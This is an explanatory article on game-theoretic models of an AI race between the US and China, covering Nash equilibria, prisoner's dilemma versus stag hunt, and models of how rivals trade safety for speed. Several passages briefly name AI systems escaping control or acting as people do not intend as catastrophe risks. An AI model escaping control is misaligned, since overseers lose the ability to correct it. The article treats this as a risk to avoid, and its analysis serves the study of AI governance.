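# Nash equilibrium in an AI race between blocs: why a worse outcome persists when every side knows it is worse

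## What a Nash equilibrium is, shown with two blocs

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. The American mathematician John Nash defined the concept in 1950 as part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists have used it to study competing firms, and scholars of international relations have used it to study arms races. More recently, researchers have applied it to the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the United States and China lead. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

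An equilibrium does not have to be good for anyone. Two rivals can both keep racing, even though both believe they would be better off if neither did, because each would do worse by stopping alone.

### The players and their choices

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to them, and the payoffs from each combination of strategies. Here each player is a bloc, meaning a state or group of states that acts as one with its AI firms. Each bloc can either race, developing AI as fast as possible and cutting back on safety work to do so, or show restraint, developing AI more slowly or pausing so that safety work keeps up.

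A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome, after accounting for its risks. Payoffs can include unselfish concerns, so a government that cares about the survival of people everywhere can still end up in a dilemma. The analysis does not compare one player's payoffs with another's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. A payoff of 60 to Washington need not represent the same value as a payoff of 60 to Beijing.

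Nash's definition works for any number of players, and the real competition has more than two, but modellers usually assume two. They do so partly because the strongest developers are in the United States and China, and partly because two players with two strategies each produce only four outcomes, which anyone can check by hand, while a third bloc would make eight. Abraham and colleagues, at the US research organisation RAND, model two countries that steer their own firms, and leave additional players for later work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also has two primary actors, the United States and China. Whether a bloc really behaves like one player is a separate problem.

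### Best replies and equilibrium

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, put this in terms of one list of strategies "countering" another. A list counters another if each player's strategy in it does as well as possible against what the other players do in the list it counters. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, restated the condition as an equation, which amounts to this inequality:

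pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; tᵢ), for every player i and every strategy tᵢ open to that player.

Here s is the full list of strategies, pᵢ(s) is what player i receives from it, and (s; tᵢ) is the same list with only player i's strategy changed, to tᵢ. An equilibrium is strict if every such switch would leave the player who makes it worse off.

Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise by choosing among their strategies with fixed probabilities. Any finite model of an AI race therefore has an equilibrium, but we still have to find it and work out how good it is.

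One strategy dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. If a player has only two strategies and one dominates the other, it is the player's dominant strategy. Nash observed that no equilibrium can contain the dominated one, which makes equilibria easier to find.

### Four outcomes, one survivor

Suppose two blocs face the payoffs below. In each cell Bloc 1's payoff comes first.

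| | Bloc 2 holds back | Bloc 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Bloc 1 races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Game theorists have standard letters for these four numbers. T, for temptation, is what a bloc gets by racing while its rival holds back (66). R, for reward, is what each gets when both hold back (60). P, for punishment, is what each gets when both race (50), and S, for sucker, is what a bloc gets by holding back while its rival races (34). The numbers are illustrative, but they fit the payoff formula of Abraham and colleagues, in which both countries bear the extra risk if either one races. S is so low because the bloc that holds back alone will probably come second and also bears the risk its rival created.

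To find the equilibria, take each cell in turn and let one bloc at a time reconsider.

If both blocs hold back, each gets 60. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because Bloc 1 would get 66 if it alone switched to racing. Bloc 2 has the same option, but one profitable switch is enough to rule out an equilibrium.

If Bloc 1 races while Bloc 2 holds back, Bloc 1 has no reason to switch, since holding back would lower its payoff from 66 to 60. But Bloc 2 could raise its payoff from 34 to 50 by racing too, so this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. The same is true with the roles reversed.

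If both blocs race, each has 50. Either bloc would drop to 34 if it stopped alone, so mutual racing is a strict Nash equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium among the four cells.

Checking for dominance gives the same result faster. If its rival holds back, a bloc gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy for both blocs. This also rules out any equilibrium in which a bloc holds back some of the time at random. A bloc can tell that racing is better from its own payoffs alone, without guessing what the other will do.

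### How an equilibrium can be worse for everyone

One outcome is Pareto-worse than another if at least one player prefers the second and no player prefers the first. Mutual racing is Pareto-worse than mutual restraint because both blocs get 50 when they could have had 60. It is the only one of the four outcomes that is Pareto-worse than another. In each lopsided outcome, one bloc gets only 34, but the other gets 66 and would be worse off in any other outcome.

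So the only stable outcome is one that both blocs would agree to leave. A switch by Bloc 1 moves the outcome up or down the table, and a switch by Bloc 2 moves it left or right. Moving diagonally from mutual racing to mutual restraint requires both blocs to switch at once. Nash's test never compares those two cells because it changes only one bloc's choice at a time. Nash stated that the theory rests on the "absence of coalitions", meaning that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating.

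A strong Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that also withstands joint changes by any group of players who would all benefit. Mutual racing fails this test because each bloc would gain 10 if both switched to restraint together. Mutual restraint is not even an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because either bloc would gain 6 by racing alone. The example has no strong equilibrium. Taking turns racing while the other bloc holds back would not help either, because each bloc would average 50, the midpoint of 66 and 34, which is no better than racing together.

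The same pattern appears in one of the small examples in Nash's 1951 paper. Two players can each have 1, but the equilibrium gives each of them −1, because a player who deviates from the good outcome gets 10 and leaves the other with −10. Nash lists the −1 outcome as the solution and does not mention that both players lose by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied a game of this type at RAND in 1950, seem to have regarded it as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. At an equilibrium, nobody has a reason to move alone, but it does not follow that rational blocs ought to be there or that real ones always will be.

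### Two differences that sort the games

The result above depends on two subtractions, and they separate two quite different motives for racing.

The gain from breaking restraint, T minus R, is what a bloc wins by racing while its rival holds back, compared with mutual restraint. Here it is 66 − 60 = 6. The loss from stopping alone, P minus S, is what a bloc loses by holding back while its rival races, compared with mutual racing. Here it is 50 − 34 = 16. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls the first quantity greed and the second fear. The labels are a little misleading, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* stresses that they stand for differences between payoffs, not states of mind.

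If both blocs prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R above P), the signs of these two differences determine which game they are in. The table shows how small changes to the running example turn it into a different game. The last column omits equilibria in which blocs randomise.

| Game | Change to the example | Gain from breaking restraint (T − R) | Loss from stopping alone (P − S) | Equilibria |
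|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 6 | 16 | both race |
| Stag hunt | T falls to 56 | −4 | 16 | both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | S rises to 52 | 6 | −2 | one races and the other holds back |
| Harmony | T falls to 56, S rises to 52 | −4 | −2 | both hold back |
| Deadlock | P rises to 62 | 6 | 28 | both race |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects held in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. But if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

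In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each will go for the stag if he trusts the other to do the same, and will otherwise settle for a hare. If the AI race is a stag hunt, a bloc would rather hold back when its rival does, and would race only because it expected the rival to race.

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. A race between blocs would be chicken if a second racer made it so dangerous that a bloc would rather let its rival win than race too. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, and Clifton notes that this can end in a crash. With the numbers in the table, each bloc would race with probability three-quarters, so both would race about 56 percent of the time. Abraham and colleagues consider the conditions for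 chicken generally unrealistic for AGI. Their judgement depends on their model's assumption that the catastrophic risk is the same whether one country races or both do. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger.

Harmony needs little comment, since restraint is then dominant and there is nothing to solve.

In deadlock, both differences are positive, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so both blocs race. But P exceeds R, which means both blocs prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The outcome is therefore not a collective failure by their own standards, though an outsider might still deplore it.

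Other papers use the same scheme with different names or signs. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) calls the two differences the strengths of a "gamble-intending" and a "risk-averting" dilemma. *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (2021) subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the signs, so two positive numbers mean harmony.

### Three claims that people run together

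People who call the AI race a trap usually combine three claims: that mutual racing is an equilibrium, that it is the only equilibrium, and that it is worse for everyone than mutual restraint. Each claim depends on its own condition, and each can be true while another is false.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium if each bloc would do worse by stopping alone than by continuing to race (P above S). For it to be the only equilibrium, at least one bloc must also gain by breaking mutual restraint (T above R), and one is enough. Suppose Bloc 1 has the payoffs of the running example, while Bloc 2 would get only 56 from racing against a rival that held back. Bloc 2 would then prefer to hold back if Bloc 1 did. But Bloc 1 will race whatever Bloc 2 does. Bloc 2 can work that out if it knows Bloc 1's payoffs, and its best reply is to race as well. Whether mutual racing is worse for both blocs than mutual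 restraint depends only on whether R is above P.

So we can't learn much about which game two blocs are in from seeing them race, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. In a stag hunt, the blocs could stay at mutual restraint if they reached it, because neither would want to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, something would have to keep them there. In deadlock, both would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

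People often blur these distinctions in public argument. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium would be extremely unstable, because of the incentive to race ahead and "the fear that others will act on this incentive". He at least names both motives. The commentator Hunter Ash wrote in 2026: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." A central part of Ash's case is that a bloc has lost if it abstains while its rival secretly succeeds. This is a good reason to think that stopping alone leaves a bloc worse off, and hence that racing is an equilibrium, but it does not show that racing is the only one. In the post's model, however terrible it is to lose the race, that never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because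 the comparison between T and R does not include the loser's payoff.

Researchers disagree mainly about that comparison. Root starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The LessWrong post and Abraham and colleagues hold that it can be either, depending on how the danger of racing weighs against the prize. In both games, a bloc that is sure its rival will race does best to race too, so the disagreement is over what a bloc should do when it is sure its rival will hold back.

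## When racing is the best reply

A bloc whose rival is sure to hold back has to weigh what it would gain from extra speed against the danger that speed would create. Abraham and colleagues include both in a one-shot model that has only four quantities and can be solved by hand. They also have a repeated version, but the one-shot version is enough to show what drives the choice.

### Four quantities, two games

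Two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back. Exactly one of them, the first mover, then develops AGI and receives A. The other receives B, the value of adopting AGI once the first mover has built it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the country that holds back comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either races, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse of AGI to make weapons, loss of control over it, and instability that ends in war between great powers.

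In the letters already introduced, the expected payoffs are:

- both hold back: R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- race alone: T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- both race: P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- hold back alone: S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

If k stands for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from breaking restraint, T − R, is k − c, and the loss from stopping alone, P − S, is k. The first factor, 0.5 − x, is the extra chance of winning that a bloc gets by racing while its rival holds back, or gives up by holding back while its rival races. The second factor, A − B, is the first-mover advantage, the difference between the payoff of the bloc that gets there first and that of the other.

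If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, then k is 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the game depends on c.

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone (T) | 66 | 51 |
| Both hold back (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Both race (P) | 50 | 35 |
| Hold back alone (S) | 34 | 19 |
| Gain from breaking restraint (k − c) | 6 | −9 |
| Loss from stopping alone (k) | 16 | 16 |
| Game | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |

The first column shows the running example. In the second, racing is dangerous enough that a bloc prefers to hold back if its rival does. This preference changes where c equals k, at 16.

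That comparison depends on how much a bloc gains by racing as well as on the danger, and the gain gets less attention than it deserves. If racing barely improved a bloc's odds, so that x was 0.45, k would be only 4. The blocs would then be in a stag hunt even with c at 10 and the prize for coming first as large as before. Because x cannot fall below zero, k can never exceed half of A − B, which is 40 with these numbers. Once c passes 40, no advantage in speed can make breaking restraint worthwhile.

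### Why more danger does not end the race

A bloc whose rival is racing bears the cost c whether or not it races too, so c cancels out of the loss from stopping alone. Only the blocs' chances of coming first affect its decision. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large c becomes.

If c is 70, for example, both blocs get −10 from racing together, but a bloc that stopped alone would get −26. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" in a model of investment under uncertainty, where states race for AGI despite expecting a net loss because leading is still better than following. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That conclusion is too strong for the game with c at 70. Each bloc would get 60 if both held back and only 6 by racing alone, so a pause that both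 believed in would hold even with the payoffs unchanged.

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the racing equilibrium disappears only if k is negative. That could happen if haste backfired and pushed x above one half, for example because minor accidents provoked a public backlash that stalled the country that hurried. It could also happen if B exceeded A because a latecomer could cheaply copy what the pioneer had paid for. Either change alone would leave mutual restraint as the only equilibrium. Their appendix pairs the two changes, but together they would make k positive, because k would be the product of two negative factors. Racing would make a bloc likelier to come second, and second place would be better than first, so racing would again be the best reply.

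A more plausible way out opens if a second racer adds to the danger, a case that Abraham and colleagues leave to future work. Let each bloc pay c₁ if one races and c₂ if both do. The gain from breaking restraint becomes k − c₁, and the loss from stopping alone becomes k − (c₂ − c₁). What matters to a bloc that already faces a racer is the danger it would add by joining in. With k still at 16:

| Danger from the first racer (c₁) | Danger the second racer adds (c₂ − c₁) | Gain from breaking restraint | Loss from stopping alone | Game |
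|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 0 | −9 | 16 | stag hunt |
| 10 | 20 | 6 | −4 | chicken |
| 25 | 20 | −9 | −4 | harmony |

The game can be a stag hunt only if the first racer creates more danger than the second adds, and chicken only if the second adds more. If each racer adds the same amount, both differences equal k − c₁, and the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony as the danger grows.

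How much danger a second racer adds depends partly on the technology. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can prevent or defeat later ones. Under that assumption, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer adds no danger. If a loser's system could also escape control, or if a close contest made war more likely, each additional racer would increase the danger.

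Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider the objection that, once a rival is racing, most of the danger exists anyway and joining in raises it "only slightly". They decline to say whether a bloc should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. But even a slight increase in the chance of a very large loss can change a bloc's best reply. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each bloc, and its probability is 10 percent with one racer and 12 percent with two. Joining in would then add 20 to a bloc's expected loss and bring a gain of only 16, so its best reply to a racing rival would be to stay out. With these numbers, joining in breaks even if it raises the probability of catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points, and no one can estimate the increase nearly that precisely.

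### Rivalry without catastrophe

Those who see a prisoner's dilemma usually argue from the size of the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, would give a decisive military advantage, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In the model, he is claiming that A − B is enormous. A larger A − B raises k and so strengthens both motives for racing. But it produces a prisoner's dilemma only if k also exceeds c, which we can't determine from the size of the prize alone.

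Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing but reconstruct it from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else; a state's security and prosperity depend on who obtains that advantage; and some rival is already racing or probably will. They represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone.

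*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a paper mostly about the cost of checking what AI systems do, gives a more formal version in a short passage on geopolitics. It defines each economy's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. Because safety work slows the growth of capability in this model, each economy cuts safety to the lowest workable level, whatever the other does.

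Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, but their formula produces one only if ψ is above 1. Suppose a bloc's capability is 10 if it shows restraint and 14 if it races. Racing always adds 4 to the bloc's own security, so it is the dominant strategy for every ψ. If ψ is 1.5, mutual restraint gives each bloc −5 and mutual racing gives each −7, so both would prefer mutual restraint. If ψ is 0.5, mutual restraint gives each bloc 5 and mutual racing gives each 7. This second game is a deadlock, in which both blocs are content to race because each cares more about its own progress than about its rival's.

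Mutual racing looks bad to Catalini and colleagues whatever the value of ψ because of the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not act as people intend. Their security formula leaves out this danger because, they explain, defeat by a more capable opponent is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a prospective one. Setting c to zero in the model of Abraham and colleagues has much the same effect. Racing is then dominant for every positive k, but mutual racing is exactly as good as mutual restraint because each bloc has an even chance of winning either way. Rivalry is enough to make blocs race, but they regret it only if the rivalry is intense or they count catastrophe as a loss. If they do count it, racing may no longer be dominant.

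### Survival without a prize

The comparison with nuclear weapons gives a prisoner's dilemma if one thinks of building the weapons, and a stag hunt if one thinks of using them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works through both cases. Suppose building costs 1, and a country that alone has the bomb can take 2 from its rival. A country then gets 1 if it alone builds, 0 if neither builds, −1 if both build and −2 if only its rival builds. Now suppose both countries are armed and can retaliate. Peace yields 0, while striking first yields −2 because the other side strikes back. If the rival does strike, striking too yields −4 instead of −5 because it weakens the attack. The post places AI closer to the second case, since a builder can fall victim to its own creation.

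Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same game from their opponents' premises. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, an outlook that scholars of international relations call defensive realism. They then derive three dangers from these premises:

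- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip plants before the project succeeds.
- A decisive advantage requires capabilities to rise extremely fast, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail.
- The few people in command of such a system could overpower the institutions of their own country, so a victory for the United States might not be a victory for liberal democracy.

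The first danger involves a dilemma about secrecy. If China can steal the results of an American project, the United States gains no lasting lead, but if the project is secure, China has a stronger motive to attack. Katzke and Futerman allow three reasons China might not attack: it might not grasp what is at stake, might not know how advanced the project is, or might expect to win the race. They regard the first as inconsistent with the case for racing and the second as unlikely. The third would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

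In the terms of the earlier model, Katzke and Futerman argue that c grows with A − B. If c is a fixed fraction of A − B, the size of the prize cancels out of the comparison between k and c, and the result depends only on whether that fraction is smaller than 0.5 − x. When x is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2. The running example is below it, since c is an eighth of A − B, while the version with c at 25 is above it. Someone who thinks the danger grows in proportion to the prize therefore can't establish a prisoner's dilemma by stressing how much is at stake. Katzke and Futerman believe the danger grows faster than that, because a more decisive weapon is both more harmful and harder to control.

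Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. These values treat the first number in each cell of their table as the second player's payoff, the only reading that fits their text. A bloc that broke mutual restraint would see its payoff fall from 10 to 2, so the game is a stag hunt by a wide margin.

The wide margin depends heavily on the assumption of defensive realism. A state that wants only to survive has nothing to gain from dominating a rival that poses no threat, so even a modest chance of disaster is enough to make it hold back when its rival does. A state that wanted supremacy for its own sake, or for the wealth it would bring, might accept a considerable risk to get it. Catalini and colleagues leave catastrophe out of the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman leave out most of the benefit of winning,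 which helps explain why they arrive at different games.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, contend that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for a state that expects its rival to hold back too. It would be rational whatever the rival did only if the game were harmony. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development, which could give each state reason to expect the other to hold back.

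### How likely a catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates the break-even point between a world with no danger and a world with no prize. If nobody builds superintelligence, both blocs get 0. If one bloc builds it safely, that bloc gets W and the other gets L, which is negative. With probability p, the system causes a catastrophe and both get D, also negative. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first.

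A bloc that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. Breaking restraint pays only if this is above 0, so (1 − p)W must exceed p|D|. Rearranged, the condition is:

p < W / (W + |D|)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The threshold reaches 50 percent only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Hunter Ash, who claimed that the race cannot stop, thought an agreement feasible only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Under this formula, the threshold would be that high only if catastrophe were less bad than winning is good.

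With W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 0. At 20 percent, the game is a stag hunt. Racing alone is then worth −10, less than the 0 from mutual restraint, but holding back alone is worth −26, less than the −18 from mutual racing. A side that stops racing alone loses (1 − p)(W − L)/2, where p is the chance of catastrophe. That loss falls only from 9.5 to 8 between the two cases and reaches zero only when catastrophe is certain. So in this model too, as the danger rises, mutual restraint becomes stable long before mutual racing becomes unstable.

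If winning would help a bloc more than losing would hurt it, and catastrophe is very unlikely, both blocs may prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. With L at −4 and p at 1 percent, mutual racing is worth about 2 to each bloc, against 0 for mutual restraint. This situation is called deadlock, and neither bloc would gain from a treaty to stop racing.

### Slowing down and stopping are different games

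In the post's model, fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but in Abraham and colleagues' model it can. With c still at 25, which gave a stag hunt, lowering the loser's payoff B from 20 to −30 raises k from 16 to 26. A bloc then gains 1 by breaking restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Both results are correct because the two models define restraint differently. In the post, as in Katzke and Futerman's argument, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody loses the race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it means that both countries continue at a slower pace until one of them wins. Each country has a 50% chance of losing even if both keep the agreement, and a country that dreads losing can improve its odds by cheating.

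A halt is not always easier to sustain than a slowdown. Suppose a world without AGI is worth 60 to each bloc, and a bloc that breaks a halt is sure to come first. Breaking the halt then gains it 100 − 60 − c, or 40 − c, regardless of B, the value of coming second. Cheating on a slowdown gains 0.2 × (100 − B) − c. If B is 20, this is 16 − c, and the slowdown is easier to sustain. If B is −200, it is 60 − c, and the halt is easier. The worse a bloc thinks it would be to come second, the stronger the case for a halt over a slowdown.

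A bloc could also avoid losing if both blocs got transformative AI at around the same time. According to an essay in Lawfare, cooperation could help the two superpowers do this, which would preserve the balance of power. The gap between first and second place would shrink while both cooperated, but a bloc that broke away could still hope to reopen it.

### Whether the winner gets a prize

The argument so far assumes that coming first is very valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt this. A decisive advantage may require a long lead. If AI improves through many small steps, a bloc at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but have no decisive edge over one at step 29. Long leads are hard to hold because followers can train their own systems on a leader's outputs or steal its model. In 2025, security at the leading companies fell well short of what would stop a determined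 state. A follower that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The history of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, suggests that technical leadership does not quickly lead to military dominance.

The strongest argument for racing is that AI may soon speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would also make losing control of AI more likely, and that if control were lost, no state would hold the advantage. They do not call any of these considerations conclusive.

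They make their case by changing the racing view's payoffs in three steps, and say that only the order of the numbers should matter.

| Step | Race alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| The prize is less certain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | borderline |
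| Cooperation reduces the dangers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | stag hunt |

The paper's longest argument, about the dangers of a race, does not change the game because the paper applies it only to mutual racing. A bloc that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and if the paper had lowered that payoff too, the danger alone might have produced a stag hunt. After the third row, a bloc neither gains nor loses by breaking restraint. Only the last step makes mutual restraint clearly better than cheating, and it relies on the benefits that cooperation would bring by limiting the dangers of AI and perhaps of war, so the payoffs already include part of the solution.

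In the model of Abraham and colleagues, doubts about the prize can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If A is 80 and B is 40, the first-mover advantage is half what it was and k falls to 8. With the danger, c, still at 10, a bloc that races alone gets 58, less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint. But if c also halves, to 5, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Which game the blocs are in therefore depends on which dangers would remain if the prize shrank. An AI system can escape control whether or not it would have won a war. The risk that a rival attacks first depends much more on the belief that the winner takes everything, so critics who doubt the prize should expect less of that danger too.

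Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), also liken global AI competition to a stag hunt, but they place the benefits of cooperation outside the race to AGI. Part of their "stag" is avoiding mistakes, such as using AI recklessly in a conflict or escalating because one side overestimates the threat from the other. These benefits appeal even to a government that thinks superintelligence is far off. But they affect the choice between racing and restraint only if a bloc would lose them by racing, and rivals can race in one field while they trade and talk in others.

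### How decision-makers weigh catastrophe

The threshold W/(W + |D|) depends on how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is, a ratio nobody can observe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites the heads of AI companies as evidence that decision-makers take the danger seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero". For someone who thinks catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it makes racing against a restrained rival a mistake.

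But we can infer little about someone's ratio from their estimate of the probability. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing in time to benefit personally has an unusually large W. A leader who gives less weight to distant harms has a smaller |D|. If that leader counts a catastrophe half as much because it lies in the future, a ratio of 9 becomes 4.5, and the threshold rises from 10 to about 18 percent. Company heads also don't set a state's strategy, and what governments appear to believe is a separate question.

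A government does not have to be reckless to build a system that might kill everyone. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, because building carries a 10 percent risk and holding back carries a 20 percent risk. This is still consistent with a stag hunt, because the United States would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10 percent.

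Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards in the same way. If they don't, the less worried one decides the outcome. Suppose both blocs think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent. The first will race whatever the second does, so the second will race too, as in the earlier example of two blocs with unequal payoffs.

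## How far safety is cut, and what a lead changes

A bloc that races can skip one round of safety tests or most of them, and how many it skips may depend on how close its rival is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treated safety as a matter of degree and worked out how much of it rivals would give up in equilibrium. Their report, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was published in *AI & Society* in 2016, and much of the later modelling builds on it.

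### Trading safety for speed

The model has any number of teams, which could be firms or blocs. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters, because the model ends when the first AI is built.

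A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − h, where h measures hostility, or "enmity" in the original. At h = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at h = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the same model, explains that at h = 0.4 a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

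Hostility in this sense is a ratio, so it can be low even between bitter enemies. In the running example, winning is worth 100 to a bloc and coming second is worth 20, a difference of 80. If a disaster would leave the bloc with 0, which is 100 less than winning, h is 80/100, or 0.8. If a disaster would leave it with −900, h is 80/1,000, or 0.08. A government therefore becomes less "hostile" in the model if it comes to see catastrophe as far worse than defeat, even if it likes its rival no better.

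The last parameter, μ, sets how much teams can differ. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, the teams are so alike that the winner is likely to be whichever takes the most risk.

### What a lead buys

When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

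s = Δ/h if Δ is less than h, and s = 1 otherwise.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and hostility is 0.8. The winner's safety is then 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster.

The runner-up's options explain this result. To overtake a leader with a safety level of 0.25, the runner-up would have to cut its own to just under 0.05, and winning would then be worth about 0.05. Losing is also worth 0.05 (0.25 × 0.2), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were more careful and chose 0.5, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3 and would get nearly 0.3, instead of the 0.1 it would get by losing. So the leader can raise its safety level only as far as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

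With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety would be 0.5, and with a lead of 0.8 it could take every precaution. Halving hostility raises safety as much as doubling the lead, since safety depends only on the ratio of the two. The runner-up never wins in this version of the model, but its presence determines how dangerous the winner's AI is.

### More rivals and more hostility

Extra rivals raise the risk mainly by shrinking the lead. With n teams, the leader is on average μ/(n + 1) ahead of the second-best team. If μ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If h is also 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. With two teams, halving h would lower it from 67 to 42 percent. A third bloc makes no difference here unless it is strong enough to come first or second.

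The number of teams also matters when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × h, so the team's expected gain is εsh/μ. The team also gives up ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if it wins. The two amounts are equal when s = μ/(hn), and safety is capped at 1. Adding teams can lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be. With μ at 2 and h at 1, two teams would take every precaution, while five would choose a safety level of 0.4.

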